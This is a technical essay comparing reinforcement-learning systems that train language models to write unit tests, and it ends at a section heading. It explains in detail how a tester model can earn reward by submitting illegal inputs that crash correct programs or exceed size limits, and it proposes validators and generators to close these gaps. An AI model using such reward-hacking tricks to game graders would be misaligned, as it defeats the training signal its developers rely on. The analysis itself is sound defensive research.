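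The tester's prompt asks for inputs that "conform to the problem's input format requirements", which is a clearer instruction than UTRL or Code-A1 gives. But it also suggests empty inputs, zeros and negative numbers, regardless of what the problem allows. For the k-th smallest element, these suggestions lead to T2 and T5. The prompt also recommends duplicates, which would lead to T1, but the labels train the tester not to write it. ACE also applies a small penalty to long inputs, which may discourage the tester from exceeding size limits to make programs time out.

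ACE already has enough information to separate T4 from T2 and T3. Programs A and C pass all the dataset tests. Neither crashes on T4, but both crash on T2, and C crashes on T3. Rejecting any input that crashes a program with a perfect dataset score would therefore keep T4 and remove T2 and T3. CURE uses programs with perfect scores in a similar way to judge its tests.

The rule would have a serious drawback, because it would discard some of the inputs ACE is meant to find. A program can pass a handful of dataset tests by luck, and an input that then makes it crash reveals a bug that the dataset missed. Like CURE's reward, the rule would also let some illegal inputs through when all the programs with perfect scores are copies of one another.

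### What fuzzers find

Fuzzers for software libraries, like Randoop, raise false alarms when they break the rules of the code they test. They need a harness, a small program that turns generated bytes into library calls, and language models can now write these harnesses. *CKGFuzzer* (2024), which describes one such system, attributes 168 of 199 distinct crashes to misuse of the library. That count may be slightly high because the system treats unclear cases as misuse, but a manual check of a tenth of them found no mistakes.

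In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on 20 C and C++ libraries. They examined every crash that a system reported as a bug after its own filtering.

| System | How it filters crashes | Reported bugs | Real bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | runs each harness briefly and drops those that fail | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | a language model reads the crash trace and summaries of the functions | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
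| ProteusFuzz | extends PromeFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | language models inspect the program's state and look up the relevant rules | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

PromptFuzz's filter is the closest to ACE's rule, which removes inputs that crash every program. The filter rejected 20,737 harnesses, but nearly all the bugs reported afterwards were false. It removes harnesses that fail quickly or on common inputs, and misses those that break a rule only on certain inputs. ACE's rule likewise misses inputs that crash only some of the programs.

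PromeFuzz's results show that a language model can misjudge crashes when it lacks the right evidence. Lyu and colleagues attribute 239 of its 315 false reports to missing facts that were visible only while the program was running. Another 55 arose because the system had not retrieved the rule that the harness broke. In one case, a harness for a video encoder could choose between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. The encoder crashed deep inside its own code, which made the fault look like the library's.

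FuzzAgent does much better by collecting this evidence, although its own developers ran the comparison. Of its 26 false reports, 12 occurred because it failed to find the relevant rule in the documentation, and another three involved rules the documentation didn't contain.

ACE probably has a much lower share of false failures than the three weaker fuzzers, because a library's rules, unlike a programming problem's, may be scattered across many files or known only to its maintainers. ACE's inputs are also complete pieces of text that a checker can read without running anything. The fuzzing results are better evidence about crude crash filters than about how often ACE's tester breaks the rules.

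### The tests ACE's tester wrote

Huang and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen tests from the final round of training. They classed 30.2% as boundary and extreme values, 24.1% as format-sensitive inputs, 22.7% as combinations of difficult conditions, and 12.3% as large inputs. The remaining 10.7% fitted none of these categories. The decimals are odd, because 100 tests with one category each should give whole percentages.

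The classification was meant to check whether the tester had settled on a single trick, and the spread of inputs across categories suggests that it hadn't. The classification uses fixed rules about features such as length, range of values and structure. It doesn't compare each input with the preconditions of its problem, so it doesn't measure how many inputs were out-of-domain. For example, an empty list counts as a boundary test whether or not the problem allows one.

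The format-sensitive tests are the most suspicious group. ACE's programs read their input as text, so the layout is one of the preconditions. Suppose the problem puts the length of the list and k on one line, and the tester puts them on two. A program that reads one line at a time crashes because the line has one number instead of two. A program that reads all the text at once and splits it at whitespace works normally. Both programs are correct, but ACE would label the input desirable. Huang and colleagues' definition of format-sensitive tests includes layouts that are "atypical but valid", but it also includes irregular spacing and unusual line structures, which may not be legal for a given problem.

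### Did the coder improve?

Huang and colleagues used ACE to train two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, for five rounds on programming-competition problems from CodeContests. On the CodeContests benchmark, the smaller model's first answer was correct 46.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the instruction-tuned version. With ten attempts per problem, the scores were 60.1% and 56.5%. The larger model scored higher on this benchmark than the model Wang and colleagues trained with CURE. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that weren't used in training, both models' first answers were correct 2 to 4 percentage points more often than those of rival systems that use expected outputs.

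Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ACE one at a time in the smaller model to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Version | Training problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACE | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Random tests instead of the trained tester's | 41.8 | 30.7 |
| Tester not trained with KTO | 40.8 | 24.9 |
| Coder trained with KTO instead of on selected programs | 41.2 | 22.9 |

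Replacing the trained tester's tests with random ones lowers the CodeContests score by 4.1 points, and leaving out KTO lowers it by 9.9. This seems to be good evidence for training the tester, because a tester that wrote mostly useless inputs would probably do no better than a random one.

The figures are hard to interpret, though. The full system scores 34.8% on CodeContests in the ablation table but 46.7% in the main results, where even the ordinary model scores 41.7%, so the two tables can't come from the same measurement. The ablation table also omits the ordinary model, so it doesn't show whether the weaker versions improved the coder at all.

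The versions in the two middle rows differ by 5.8 points on CodeContests, even though neither trains the tester. That gap is larger than the 4.1 points between full ACE and random tests. The random tests came from varied prompts, so prompt wording may matter as much as training. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the table gives only one figure for each version.

No version removes all the generated tests, so some of the overall gain may come just from fine-tuning the coder on programs that pass most of the dataset tests. This fine-tuning would help even if the tester contributed nothing.

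Still, the coder's accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off, with no sign of collapse. If the tester wrote many illegal inputs, they didn't cancel the gains. An imperfect filter can evidently leave a useful training signal, at least over five rounds.

This is probably due largely to the dataset tests. The coder learns only from programs that pass at least 80% of them, however many illegal inputs the tester writes. Illegal inputs can change which of those programs ACE selects, and may favour programs that catch every error to avoid crashing, which Huang and colleagues warn about. But they can't make ACE select a program that fails most of the dataset tests. Code-A1's coder is rewarded entirely on generated tests, so the same share of illegal inputs could do it more harm.

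## Checking tests by running a reference solution

Running each test on a reference solution works well for catching miscalculated outputs but is much weaker at catching illegal inputs. In the k-th smallest example, this check rejects T3 because the reference crashes on it, but accepts T2 because the reference returns 7. Both inputs are equally illegal, and the check treats them differently only because of how the reference is coded.

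Programs A and C are also correct, so either could have been the reference. The table shows the result of the check for each choice of reference, assuming the test expects whatever the reference returns.

| Reference | T2: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 0 | T3: `[4, 1, 7]`, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted(nums)[k-1]` | gets through | rejected |
| Program A | rejected | gets through |
| Program C | rejected | rejected |

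The false-accept rate in the break-even model therefore depends partly on how the reference solution happens to be written, and it varies from problem to problem. Even within one problem, which invalid inputs are accepted can look arbitrary. On a three-element list, `sorted(nums)[k-1]` returns a value for k = 0, −1 and −2 and crashes on every other illegal k.

Even when the input is valid and the reference solution runs without errors, its output may be only one of several correct answers. The three-number problem described earlier, from Wang and colleagues' paper, doesn't specify the order of its answers. Their sandbox compares return values with Python's `==`, so a correct program that lists the same triplets in a different order fails.

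### UTRL's two rewards

UTRL's adversarial reward, called the discrimination reward, is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one test that the reference passes. Let Pass(*C*, *T*) be 1 if program *C* passes test *T* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C*\* be the reference. For a set of tests 𝒯 and a group of programs 𝒞, the reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\Bigl[\,1-\prod_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\text{Pass}(C,T)^{\,\text{Pass}(C^{*},T)}\Bigr]$$

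The exponent does the filtering. If the reference fails a test, the exponent is 0 and the factor is 1, whatever the coder's program does. If the reference passes, the factor is 0 whenever the program fails, which makes the whole product 0 and the bracket 1. (Lee and colleagues print 1 − Pass(*C*, *T*) where this formula has Pass(*C*, *T*). That would count programs that pass at least one test, which contradicts their description and their worked example.)

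In the worked example, the tester writes five tests and the reference passes three of them. Four of the six programs fail at least one of those three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.667. The other two tests don't affect the reward, even if every program fails them.

The validity reward is the share of tests that the reference passes, with a floor on the denominator:

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\text{Pass}(C^{*},T)}{\max(|\mathcal{T}|,\,12)}$$

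Because of the floor, three tests that all pass earn 3/12, or 0.25, instead of 1. When Lee and colleagues removed the floor, the tester ended up writing only two or three trivial tests, copied from the examples in the problem statement.

Suppose the coder's programs are A, B and C, and the tester writes twelve legal tests with correct outputs, including T1. These catch only B, so with UTRL's weights of 0.85 and 0.15 the set earns a reward of 0.85/3 + 0.15, or 0.43. If the tester replaces one of the tests other than T1 with T2, the set catches all three programs and earns the maximum reward of 1. If it uses T3 instead, the reference solution crashes and the set earns 0.42.

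Nothing else in UTRL would stop T2. The Pass function requires a program to build, run the test without an error and finish within ten seconds. Lee and colleagues chose 15,249 training problems that have a solution and use text input and output, but neither criterion ensures that anyone can check the inputs. Their experiments vary the reward weights, the floor, the model and the number of training rounds, but not how UTRL treats input constraints, and their list of limitations doesn't mention constraints.

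Text input also allows illegal inputs that a function call wouldn't. Many contest problems give the length of a list on one line and the list itself on the next. If the tester writes 3 and then four numbers, a program that reads the whole second line uses all four, while one that loops three times uses only the first three. Both programs may be correct on every legal input. If the reference reads the whole line, the check accepts the test, and programs that loop three times can fail it.

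Indirect evidence suggests that such tests don't dominate. Lee and colleagues used each tester's tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B, picking the one that passed the most tests. The chosen program was correct for 14.9% of problems when UTRL's 4-billion-parameter tester wrote the tests, and for 9.8% when the same model wrote them before training. The dataset's own tests, about 200 per problem, gave 20.3%. Lee and colleagues also scored 128 programs per problem with the trained tester's tests and with the dataset's, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79.

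A tester that wrote mostly illegal inputs would probably do worse than this, because correct programs would often fail its tests. But the figures are compatible with a sizeable minority of illegal inputs, because a test that fails correct and faulty programs equally often makes the ranking noisier without reversing it. The gap between 14.9% and 20.3% could come from such tests, from wrong outputs, or from having 12 tests instead of 200.

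### Code-A1 keeps tests with wrong predictions

Code-A1 discards tests that crash the reference solution or repeat another test. If a test's only fault is a wrong predicted output, Code-A1 corrects the output and keeps the test. Wang and colleagues keep these tests to cover more cases, but a corrected test still counts as invalid.

The tester's reward, before the system has any stored failures for the problem, is

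$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,(1-P)$$

where *V* is the share of tests that are valid and *P* is the share of the new tests that the coder's program passes. The table gives the reward for a single test against program A, which is correct, and program B, which is wrong on duplicates.

| Test | Tester's prediction | Against A (correct) | Against B (wrong on duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (legal) | right: 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
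| T1 (legal) | wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| T2 (illegal) | matches the reference: 7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| T2 (illegal) | doesn't match | 0.5 | 0 |

Against B, the legal test earns more, as it should. Against A, the illegal test earns twice as much as the legal one. Even with a wrong prediction, it earns 0.5, the same as T1 with a correct one, because the software keeps the corrected test and A fails it. The tester can therefore earn a reward without predicting what the reference returns for k = 0, as long as it works out from A's code that A crashes.

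Correcting the output makes sense for T1 because the reference supplies the right answer, and discarding the test would waste a good input over a slip in the tester's reasoning. T2 has no right answer, so the same step makes whatever the reference returned the official one.

In training, each set the tester writes has five tests that count, so each test normally changes the reward by a fifth of these amounts. But if *P* covers only the tests that remain after discarding, as the paper's description implies, each discarded test increases the weight of the others. Suppose a set aimed at program A contains T2 with the right prediction and four calls that crash the reference. *V* is 0.2 and *P* is 0, so the set earns 0.6, while five legal tests with correct outputs earn only 0.5. Wang and colleagues require a fixed number of tests partly to stop the tester settling on just one, but discarding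 can still reduce a set to one test.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to find failures in another model's code. The critic writes only an input, and running a reference solution supplies the expected output. With this setup, T2 would make program A fail without the critic having to predict the reference's output.

The dataset used in *RLAC* has no reference solutions, so these also come from a language model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote candidate solutions, and *RLAC* kept only those that did very well on the dataset's tests as references, with a reported accuracy of 99.7%. A solution can pass those tests and still be wrong on a new legal input, and adversarial training pushes the test writer towards the unusual inputs on which that would happen. So even the expected output is less certain to be correct than it would be with a proven solution.

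### What Code-A1's experiments measured

Wang and colleagues score testers with a metric called Mul, which multiplies the accuracy of the tests on the benchmark's original functions by their mutation score. The mutation score is the share of slightly altered copies of a function, called mutants, that the tests detect. With five tests, their smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) reached 27.05% accuracy and a mutation score of 26.41%, so its Mul was 7.14%.

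They then varied the weight on the validity reward. Mul was 7.14 at the usual weight of 0.5 and fell to 3.94 at a weight of 0, when the tester earned reward only for making programs fail. The tester's answers became much more random, and they conclude that it was finding hard tests by chance. At a weight of 1, it wrote trivial tests that gave the coder little to learn from.

Another experiment kept the weight at 0.5 but had the tester write only calls, without predicted outputs. Accuracy fell to 11.18%, below the model's 16.29% before any training. The mutation score fell less, to 21.72%, and Mul dropped to 2.43. This is partly because the benchmark requires outputs, and a model that doesn't practise predicting them gets worse at it. The coder's average score over three benchmarks barely fell, from 56.95% to 56.59%.

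Wang and colleagues argue that output prediction also prevents "impossible tests", which the coder always fails and so can't learn from. These may include tests with illegal inputs, since a program can pass one only by matching whatever the reference solution happens to output. But the current coder would also always fail tests whose inputs are legal but too hard for it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

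These results are good evidence that rewarding agreement with the reference produces more tests that agree with it, and that this makes the tester better by the benchmark's standards. They don't measure the share of out-of-domain inputs, and such inputs could even raise Mul. Suppose the original function is `sorted(nums)[k-1]` and the mutant is `sorted(nums)[k]`. T2 with an expected output of 7 passes on the original, while the mutant returns 1, so the illegal test counts as accurate and detects the mutant.

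The benchmark figures suggest that corrected tests may be common in training. Here are Code-A1's results beside those of a self-play baseline, in which one model writes both the code and the tests, but writes the tests without seeing the code.

| Model size | Code-A1: accuracy | Code-A1: mutation score | Self-play: accuracy | Self-play: mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27.05% | 26.41% | 23.39% | 28.91% |
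| 3 billion | 30.86% | 49.56% | 29.64% | 50.92% |
| 7 billion | 37.15% | 53.14% | 35.13% | 55.57% |

Even the largest tester writes accurate tests only 37% of the time. If the training problems are similarly difficult, the software fills in the outputs for many of the tests that the coder learns from. The rows for wrong predictions in the earlier table would then describe a common case.

The coder still does well, averaging 56.95%, 66.15% and 70.72% over the three coding benchmarks at the three sizes, compared with 56.23%, 65.14% and 70.37% when it trained on human-annotated tests. Wang and colleagues also trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder on a fixed set of tests from the trained tester. It reached 56.75%, compared with 55.40% for a coder trained on the untrained tester's output.

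So the tester's tests were about as useful for training as human ones, whatever share of its inputs were illegal. The difference between Code-A1 and the human tests is small, though, at roughly a point or less. Benchmark scores also wouldn't reflect any habit that affects a program only on illegal inputs.

### ATGen and TCS require the right output

ATGen divides the tester's reward equally among a correct output, a successful attack and the right format. The tester gets the attack part only if its output is correct. A wrong prediction on T2 therefore gets only the format reward, whereas in Code-A1 it can get as much reward as a good legal test.

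TCS goes further and makes the reward either 1 or 0. In the first stage, a test scores 1 if the reference returns the predicted output and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem statement. Once about three-quarters of tests score 1, Xu and colleagues switch to a second stage, in which the coder's program must also fail the test. They found that starting with the second-stage reward gave the tester almost nothing to learn from, because its tests rarely scored 1.

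Both systems also attack only faulty programs. ATGen's targets fail at least one human-written test, and the second stage of TCS uses only programs that fail at least one dataset test. Of programs A, B and C, only B would qualify. T1 earns the full reward against B, and T2 earns no attack reward because B and the reference both return 7. Using only faulty targets removes the worst case in UTRL and Code-A1, where the target is correct and only an illegal input (or one with several right answers) can make it fail.

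Illegal inputs can still be rewarded, because a faulty program may fail on them for a reason unrelated to its fault. Suppose program D is B with C's guard in front, so it is wrong on duplicates and raises an error when k is out of range. T1 finds the real mistake and T2 only triggers the guard, but both score 1 in TCS, so a tester that can't find the mistake can use the illegal input instead.

Xu and colleagues count a crash or timeout in the tested program as a success for the tester, provided the reference runs cleanly and returns the expected output. They want the tester to find endless loops and unhandled errors as well as wrong answers. This rule is right for legal inputs, because a program that crashes on one has a bug. But on an illegal input, the tester earns a reward for a crash that the problem allows.

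Having to predict the output makes some illegal inputs harder to use, but not those that merely exceed a size limit. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, where *n* is at most a million. The reference uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the coder's program adds the numbers in a loop, which is fast enough within the limit. If the tester sets *n* to a trillion, the formula gives the answer at once, but the loop runs out of time. The tester can predict the output because the formula also works beyond the limit. The looping program could be entirely correct for UTRL and Code-A1, but for TCS it would need to have some unrelated mistake.

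ATGen's prompt equates legality with agreement with the reference. It instructs the tester that a test "MUST satisfy the problem description (i.e., the gold code should pass it)", where the gold code is the reference. The gold code passes T2 with an expected output of 7, even though T2 violates the problem description.

Li and colleagues report that 74.4% of the tests from their best 7-billion-parameter tester had correct outputs, and 37.0% also exposed a fault. For GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 41.2% and 23.4%. Illegal tests like T2 count towards both figures whenever the target fails them. With ten tests per problem, ATGen's tester chose a correct program 35.0% of the time, close to the 38.3% for human-written tests, which is better evidence that its tests are useful.

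### Where the proof needs legal inputs

TCS also uses its tester after training, to choose among *N* candidate programs. The system generates *K* tests and picks the candidate that passes the most. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the tests are independent and at least one candidate is correct, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

Here α is the chance that a test disagrees with the reference, and δ is the chance that the reference passes a test that the hardest-to-catch wrong candidate fails. The bound holds only if δ is larger than α.

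In one step, the proof relies on its assumption that all inputs are legal to conclude that a correct candidate must pass any test the reference passes. Such a test can therefore never favour a wrong candidate over a correct one. This step fails for T2, which the reference and the faulty program B pass but the correct program A fails.

It is possible to drop the assumption by adding a third quantity, which isn't in the paper. Let η be the chance that the reference passes a test and the correct candidate fails it. Among tests that agree with the reference, the wrong candidate's extra failures add δ to the correct candidate's average lead per test, and the correct candidate's own failures take away η. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes

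$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha-\eta)^2/2}$$

as long as δ − α − η is positive.

With 16 candidates and 128 tests, a margin of 0.3 limits the chance of a wrong choice to about 5%. If η is 0.1, the margin falls to 0.2 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Restoring the 5% limit would take 288 tests.

The formula also shows how illegal inputs could be mistaken for progress. If the tester learns to write illegal inputs that correct and wrong candidates fail equally often, δ and η rise by the same amount, and the tests are no better at telling correct candidates from wrong ones. Anyone who measured only α and δ would conclude that the tester had improved.

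Choosing programs by tests helps in practice. Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of problems on the TACO benchmark at the first attempt. When it wrote 16 programs and one test for each, and kept the program that passed the most tests, it solved 35.4%. Four tests per program raised this to 36.4%. The margin must therefore be positive on many problems, which limits how much harm illegal inputs can be doing. However, we can't determine η from these results.

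They measure the tests' reliability separately, by giving the model inputs from a benchmark and asking it to predict the outputs. Since the benchmark supplies the inputs, this can't detect a model that chooses invalid ones.

### A reference that checks its own input

The most direct fix is to make the reference raise an error on illegal inputs. For the k-th smallest element, this takes one line at the start of the program, `assert 1 <= k <= len(nums)`. The reference then fails on T2 as well as T3. UTRL, Code-A1, ATGen and TCS already withhold the validity and attack rewards when the reference crashes, so the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

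Reference solutions usually don't check that their input is valid. Many were written for contests, which guarantee that every input meets the stated limits, so programmers would spend time writing checks that couldn't earn them any points. TACO, the dataset behind both UTRL and TCS, takes its solutions from such contest entries. There seems to be no published count of how many reference solutions check their input, so "usually" is an inference from this incentive and a few examples. One example is the reference solution that Wang and colleagues print for the triplets problem, which has no input checks.

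Xu and colleagues give another example, a reference solution to a problem about a football match. The input lists the scores at various moments, in order, and the program has to find the greatest number of times the match could have been level. The reference solution starts with one draw, at 0:0. For each new score, it adds the number of further draws possible since the previous score, and never adds less than zero.

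A programmer could also count the draws between two scores with both ends included, then subtract one if the earlier score was itself a draw and so already counted. The two methods agree on every possible match. But suppose the tester gives the scores 3:3 and then 1:1, which is impossible because football scores never go down. Both programs start with one draw, for 0:0. The reference then adds three draws and then none, for a total of 4. The other program adds three and then subtracts one, for a total of 3, so it fails the test even though it is correct. One extra line in the reference could reject the input by checking that neither team's score has fallen.

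This repair requires someone to write the conditions for each problem, and there are 9,688 problems in Code-A1's training set and 15,249 in UTRL's. A language model could write them, but it could also get them wrong. If it wrote `k < len(nums)` for the k-th smallest element, the reference would reject every test that asks for the largest element, which is a legal boundary case and a good place to look for bugs.

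Some problem statements define what should happen on bad input, such as raising a `ValueError` when k is out of range. A test with k = 0 is then valid, and its correct result is an error. Code-A1 discards such a test even without the repair, because it treats any error raised by the reference solution as a sign of an invalid call.

A check inside the reference can also miss formatting errors in text input, because it covers only the values the reference has read. If the reference reads two lines and the tester writes three, the check never reaches the third. *CodeHacker* (2026) avoids this by using a validator, a separate program that reads the raw input before any solution runs.

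*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) also treats input validity as a separate requirement. A test succeeds if the reference runs normally and a wrong program gives a different output, crashes or times out. The prompt asks for inputs that meet every constraint in the problem statement, but this is only an instruction, so a model could break it and the test could still count as a success.

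*VeriContest* (2026) goes much further by having a model write both an input generator and a proof that the generator is correct. Verus, a tool for checking proofs about Rust programs, then verifies the generator against a formal specification of the problem. The reference solution runs only after this check, and is used only to compute the outputs.

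## Checking inputs against the stated preconditions

A reference solution is a poor test of whether an input is valid because it wasn't written to check the preconditions, which is a validator's only purpose. In the training loop, the validator belongs between the tester and the sandbox, so that rejected inputs never reach a program and the tester can't be rewarded for failures they would cause.

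For the k-th smallest element, a validator might look like this:

```python
def is_valid(nums, k):
    return (type(nums) is list
            and all(type(x) in (int, float) for x in nums)
            and type(k) is int
            and 1 <= k <= len(nums))
```

The last line rejects T2, where k is 0, T3, where k is 4 and the list has three elements, and T5, where the list is empty. It correctly accepts T1 and T4. These results don't depend on which correct program serves as the reference.

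The validator wrongly accepts lists containing NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is a special value of Python's `float` type. Checking whether NaN is smaller or larger than another number always returns false. Let T6 be the list `[2, nan, 1]` with k = 1. Python's sort finds no element smaller than the one before it, so it leaves the list unchanged and the reference returns 2. Program A looks for the minimum directly and returns 1, so it fails the test although it is correct on every list of actual numbers. Adding the condition `x == x` for each element makes the validator reject NaN, since NaN doesn't equal itself.

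### Assertions, validators and generators

The simplest check is an assertion inside the function, like the one-line repair to the reference in the previous section. Programmers call the asserted conditions a contract. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used contracts to extend HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, and a program then made about 1,000 more through small changes that preserve the data types, such as changing a whole number by one or removing an item from a list.

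Changes like these can easily make a valid input invalid. From the legal input `[4, 1, 7]` with k = 1, subtracting one from k gives T2. With k = 3, removing any item from the list leaves k too large. To avoid false alarms in comparisons with the reference, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks and discarded every input that broke one. Code-A1 uses the resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, among others to score its coder. So the inputs used to score the coder have passed a precondition check that its training inputs have not.

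Most of these contracts are short. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts 92 tasks with preconditions beyond data types in HumanEval+, presumably a later version of the benchmark. Only five of these tasks need loops, conditional statements or helper functions to express their preconditions. Contracts for contest problems are harder to write, because the input may have to be, say, a network without cycles or a list that some hidden arrangement could have produced.

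Programming contest organisers use separate validator programs to check inputs. In some rounds on the contest site Codeforces, contestants can "hack" another contestant's solution by submitting an input that makes it fail. A successful hack earns points, so hackers have much the same incentive as the tester, but the hack counts only if a validator accepts the input. Codeforces developed testlib, a library for writing validators and other contest tools.

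In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such validators for 11,690 contest problems. When a validator rejects an input, it reports which constraint the input broke and, where possible, on which line.

Generators avoid the question by constructing only legal inputs. Here the tester chooses a list and any whole number, and the generator turns the number into a legal k:

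```python
def make_input(nums, position):
    k = 1 + position % len(nums)
    return nums, k
```

The remainder after dividing by the list's length is always between 0 and the length minus one, so k is always in range. The tester can't express T2 or T3, and an empty list makes the division fail. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building text, can similarly guarantee a layout, such as one line with two numbers followed by a line with a list. But an ordinary grammar can't guarantee that the list has the length given on the first line, or that k is no larger than that length. Guaranteeing these takes additional code.

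Generators also let the tester produce inputs too large to write out directly. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model can't print a network with a million points, but it can write a short program that does. Valid inputs of that size expose slow programs, so the tester can cause timeouts without breaking the preconditions.

| Form | What it looks at | How an illegal input gets through | How it loses legal inputs |
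|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions in the function | values the function has received | a missing assertion, or a fault in the layout | an assertion is too strict |
| Separate validator | the raw input | a missing or loose rule | a rule is too strict |
| Generator or grammar | nothing, since it builds the input | a mistake in the generator | the generator can't produce them |

The last column matters especially for generators. If `make_input` drew its lists without repeated values, it could never produce T1, and the bug in program B would go undetected.

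A model can also make mistakes when writing the generator. In *CodeContests+*, the generators made mistakes often enough that Wang and colleagues ran a validator on their output and sent the errors back for revision. The test writer in *Solvita* (2026) also edits its generator whenever the validator rejects its output. A generator without a separate check is safe only if someone has shown that it is correct, as *VeriContest* does by formal proof.

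### Getting a model to write the validator

A training set with thousands of problems needs thousands of validators, so a language model has to write most of them. Wang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes interprets a constraint correctly but programs it badly, and sometimes misses the constraint altogether.

The first kind is often easy to catch. Problem statements come with sample inputs, which are legal by definition, so a validator that rejects one must be wrong. *CodeContests+* runs this check automatically and returns any failure to the model. No similar check exists for overlooked constraints, because problem statements hardly ever include illegal inputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic method for catching them. The hole in `is_valid` is an overlooked constraint, so no ordinary sample would reveal it.

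Better instructions can make oversights less likely. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which produced the HardTests dataset, has a model write a validation function instead of judging each input itself. The prompt tells the model to verify any condition that follows the words "It's guaranteed that". In one of the prompt's examples, the input is the lengths of some sticks that can't form a polygon, and the task is to find a stick to add so that they can. A validator that checked only whether the number of sticks and their lengths were within their limits would accept 3, 4 and 5, which already form a triangle. It also has to check that the longest stick is at least as long as the others together.

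The cost is modest. He et al. paid an average of $0.23 per problem for GPT-4o to write everything, including the validator, the test inputs and any special code for comparing outputs. At that price, Code-A1's 9,688 training problems would cost about $2,200.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing illegal examples. For each problem, a model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. T2 and T3 are good examples, since changing k by one makes either legal. The model then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

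The published evidence for this selection step is weak. Without the step, the share of correct programs that the finished tests reject rises from 1.2% to about 1.3%, well within the 0.3-point margin of error. That experiment used a strong model, GPT-5, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit more. Selection also can't help if the model misreads the statement as allowing k to be 0, because it will then probably label T2 as legal and write three validators that accept it.

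### CodeHacker

*CodeHacker* automates hacking in the style of Codeforces. A language model reads a problem and a contestant's program and looks for an input that breaks the program. A hack succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

1. The validator accepts the input.
2. The standard solution, which is the reference, handles the input correctly.
3. The target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or runs out of time or memory.

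UTRL and Code-A1 have versions of the second and third conditions but not the first. With program C as the target, T2 meets the second and third conditions, so only the validator rejects it.

As in *RLAC*, running the reference supplies the expected output, so the model never has to guess it for an illegal input. The validator therefore has more work to do than it would in a system that requires predictions. (The formula printed for the success rate includes only the third condition, although the text requires all three.)

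Before attacking any programs, *CodeHacker* attacks its own validator. The model writes a first version from the problem's constraints. In each round after that, it reads the current validator and produces two inputs:

- A bypass attack is an illegal input that the validator should reject, such as a list longer than the limit. If the validator accepts it, the validator is too loose.
- A rejection attack is an unusual but legal input that the validator should accept, such as a list with a single element. If the validator rejects it, the validator is too strict.

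When either attack works, the system adds the inputs to the prompt and the model rewrites the validator. The process stops after both attacks fail for a set number of consecutive rounds. For `is_valid`, a bypass attack with NaN would expose the hole, and the next version could close it.

This improves on sample inputs because it looks for both kinds of error. But the same model decides which inputs are legal. If it wrongly requires k to be smaller than the length of the list, it might offer T4, with k = 3 and three elements, as a bypass attack. A correct validator accepts T4, so the procedure would record a flaw and make the validator worse. *CodeHacker* has a second model audit the examples it uses to repair its output checker, but describes no such audit for validators. For its published benchmark, people reviewed every validator and checker that the process had changed.

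One of the corrections concerns a loose validator for a Codeforces problem about planning a party. The problem allows up to 2,000 people and 100,000 friendships, but the *CodeContests+* validator allowed about two million friendships, the number of pairs that 2,000 people can form. A correct program that is fast enough for 100,000 friendships could run out of time on two million. A tester rewarded for failures could exploit this by generating a larger input, without any insight into the program.

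### Preconditions that are hard to check

*CodeHacker* needed experts to write or repair the validator or checker by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems. This work is needed only once per problem, but at a rate of 5%, experts would have to do it for about 480 problems in Code-A1's training set and about 760 in UTRL's.

Some of these preconditions are hard to check because doing so means solving a difficult problem. For example, a statement might guarantee that a network has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once. No known method finds such a route quickly in every large network, so a validator that receives only the network may not be able to check this in time.

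A generator can guarantee a Hamiltonian path without any search by putting the points in a random order, connecting each to the next, and then adding other connections. Another possibility, which *CodeHacker* doesn't discuss, is to make the tester supply the path along with the network. The validator can check the path quickly and then remove it before the coder's program receives the input.

He et al. are less strict and let the model skip a constraint if checking it would be slow or make the code too complex. In their example, a program has to recover a hidden arrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*. For each position, the input gives the sum of all earlier numbers that are smaller than the number there. Their prompt instructs the model to check only the value of *n* and how many sums there are. The reason they give is that a generator can easily start from a real arrangement, so mistakes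 are unlikely.

That argument is reasonable for a generator that gains nothing by breaking the rule, but not for a tester that writes its own inputs and earns a reward for failures. Such a tester could submit the sums 0, 0 and 5 for *n* = 3, and the validator would accept them even though the last sum can never exceed 3. The remedy in this case is fairly simple. The reference solution can recover an arrangement from the input, and the validator can recompute the sums from it and compare them with the input. If the sums differ, or if the solution's output isn't an arrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*, the input is illegal.

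### How many existing tests are legal

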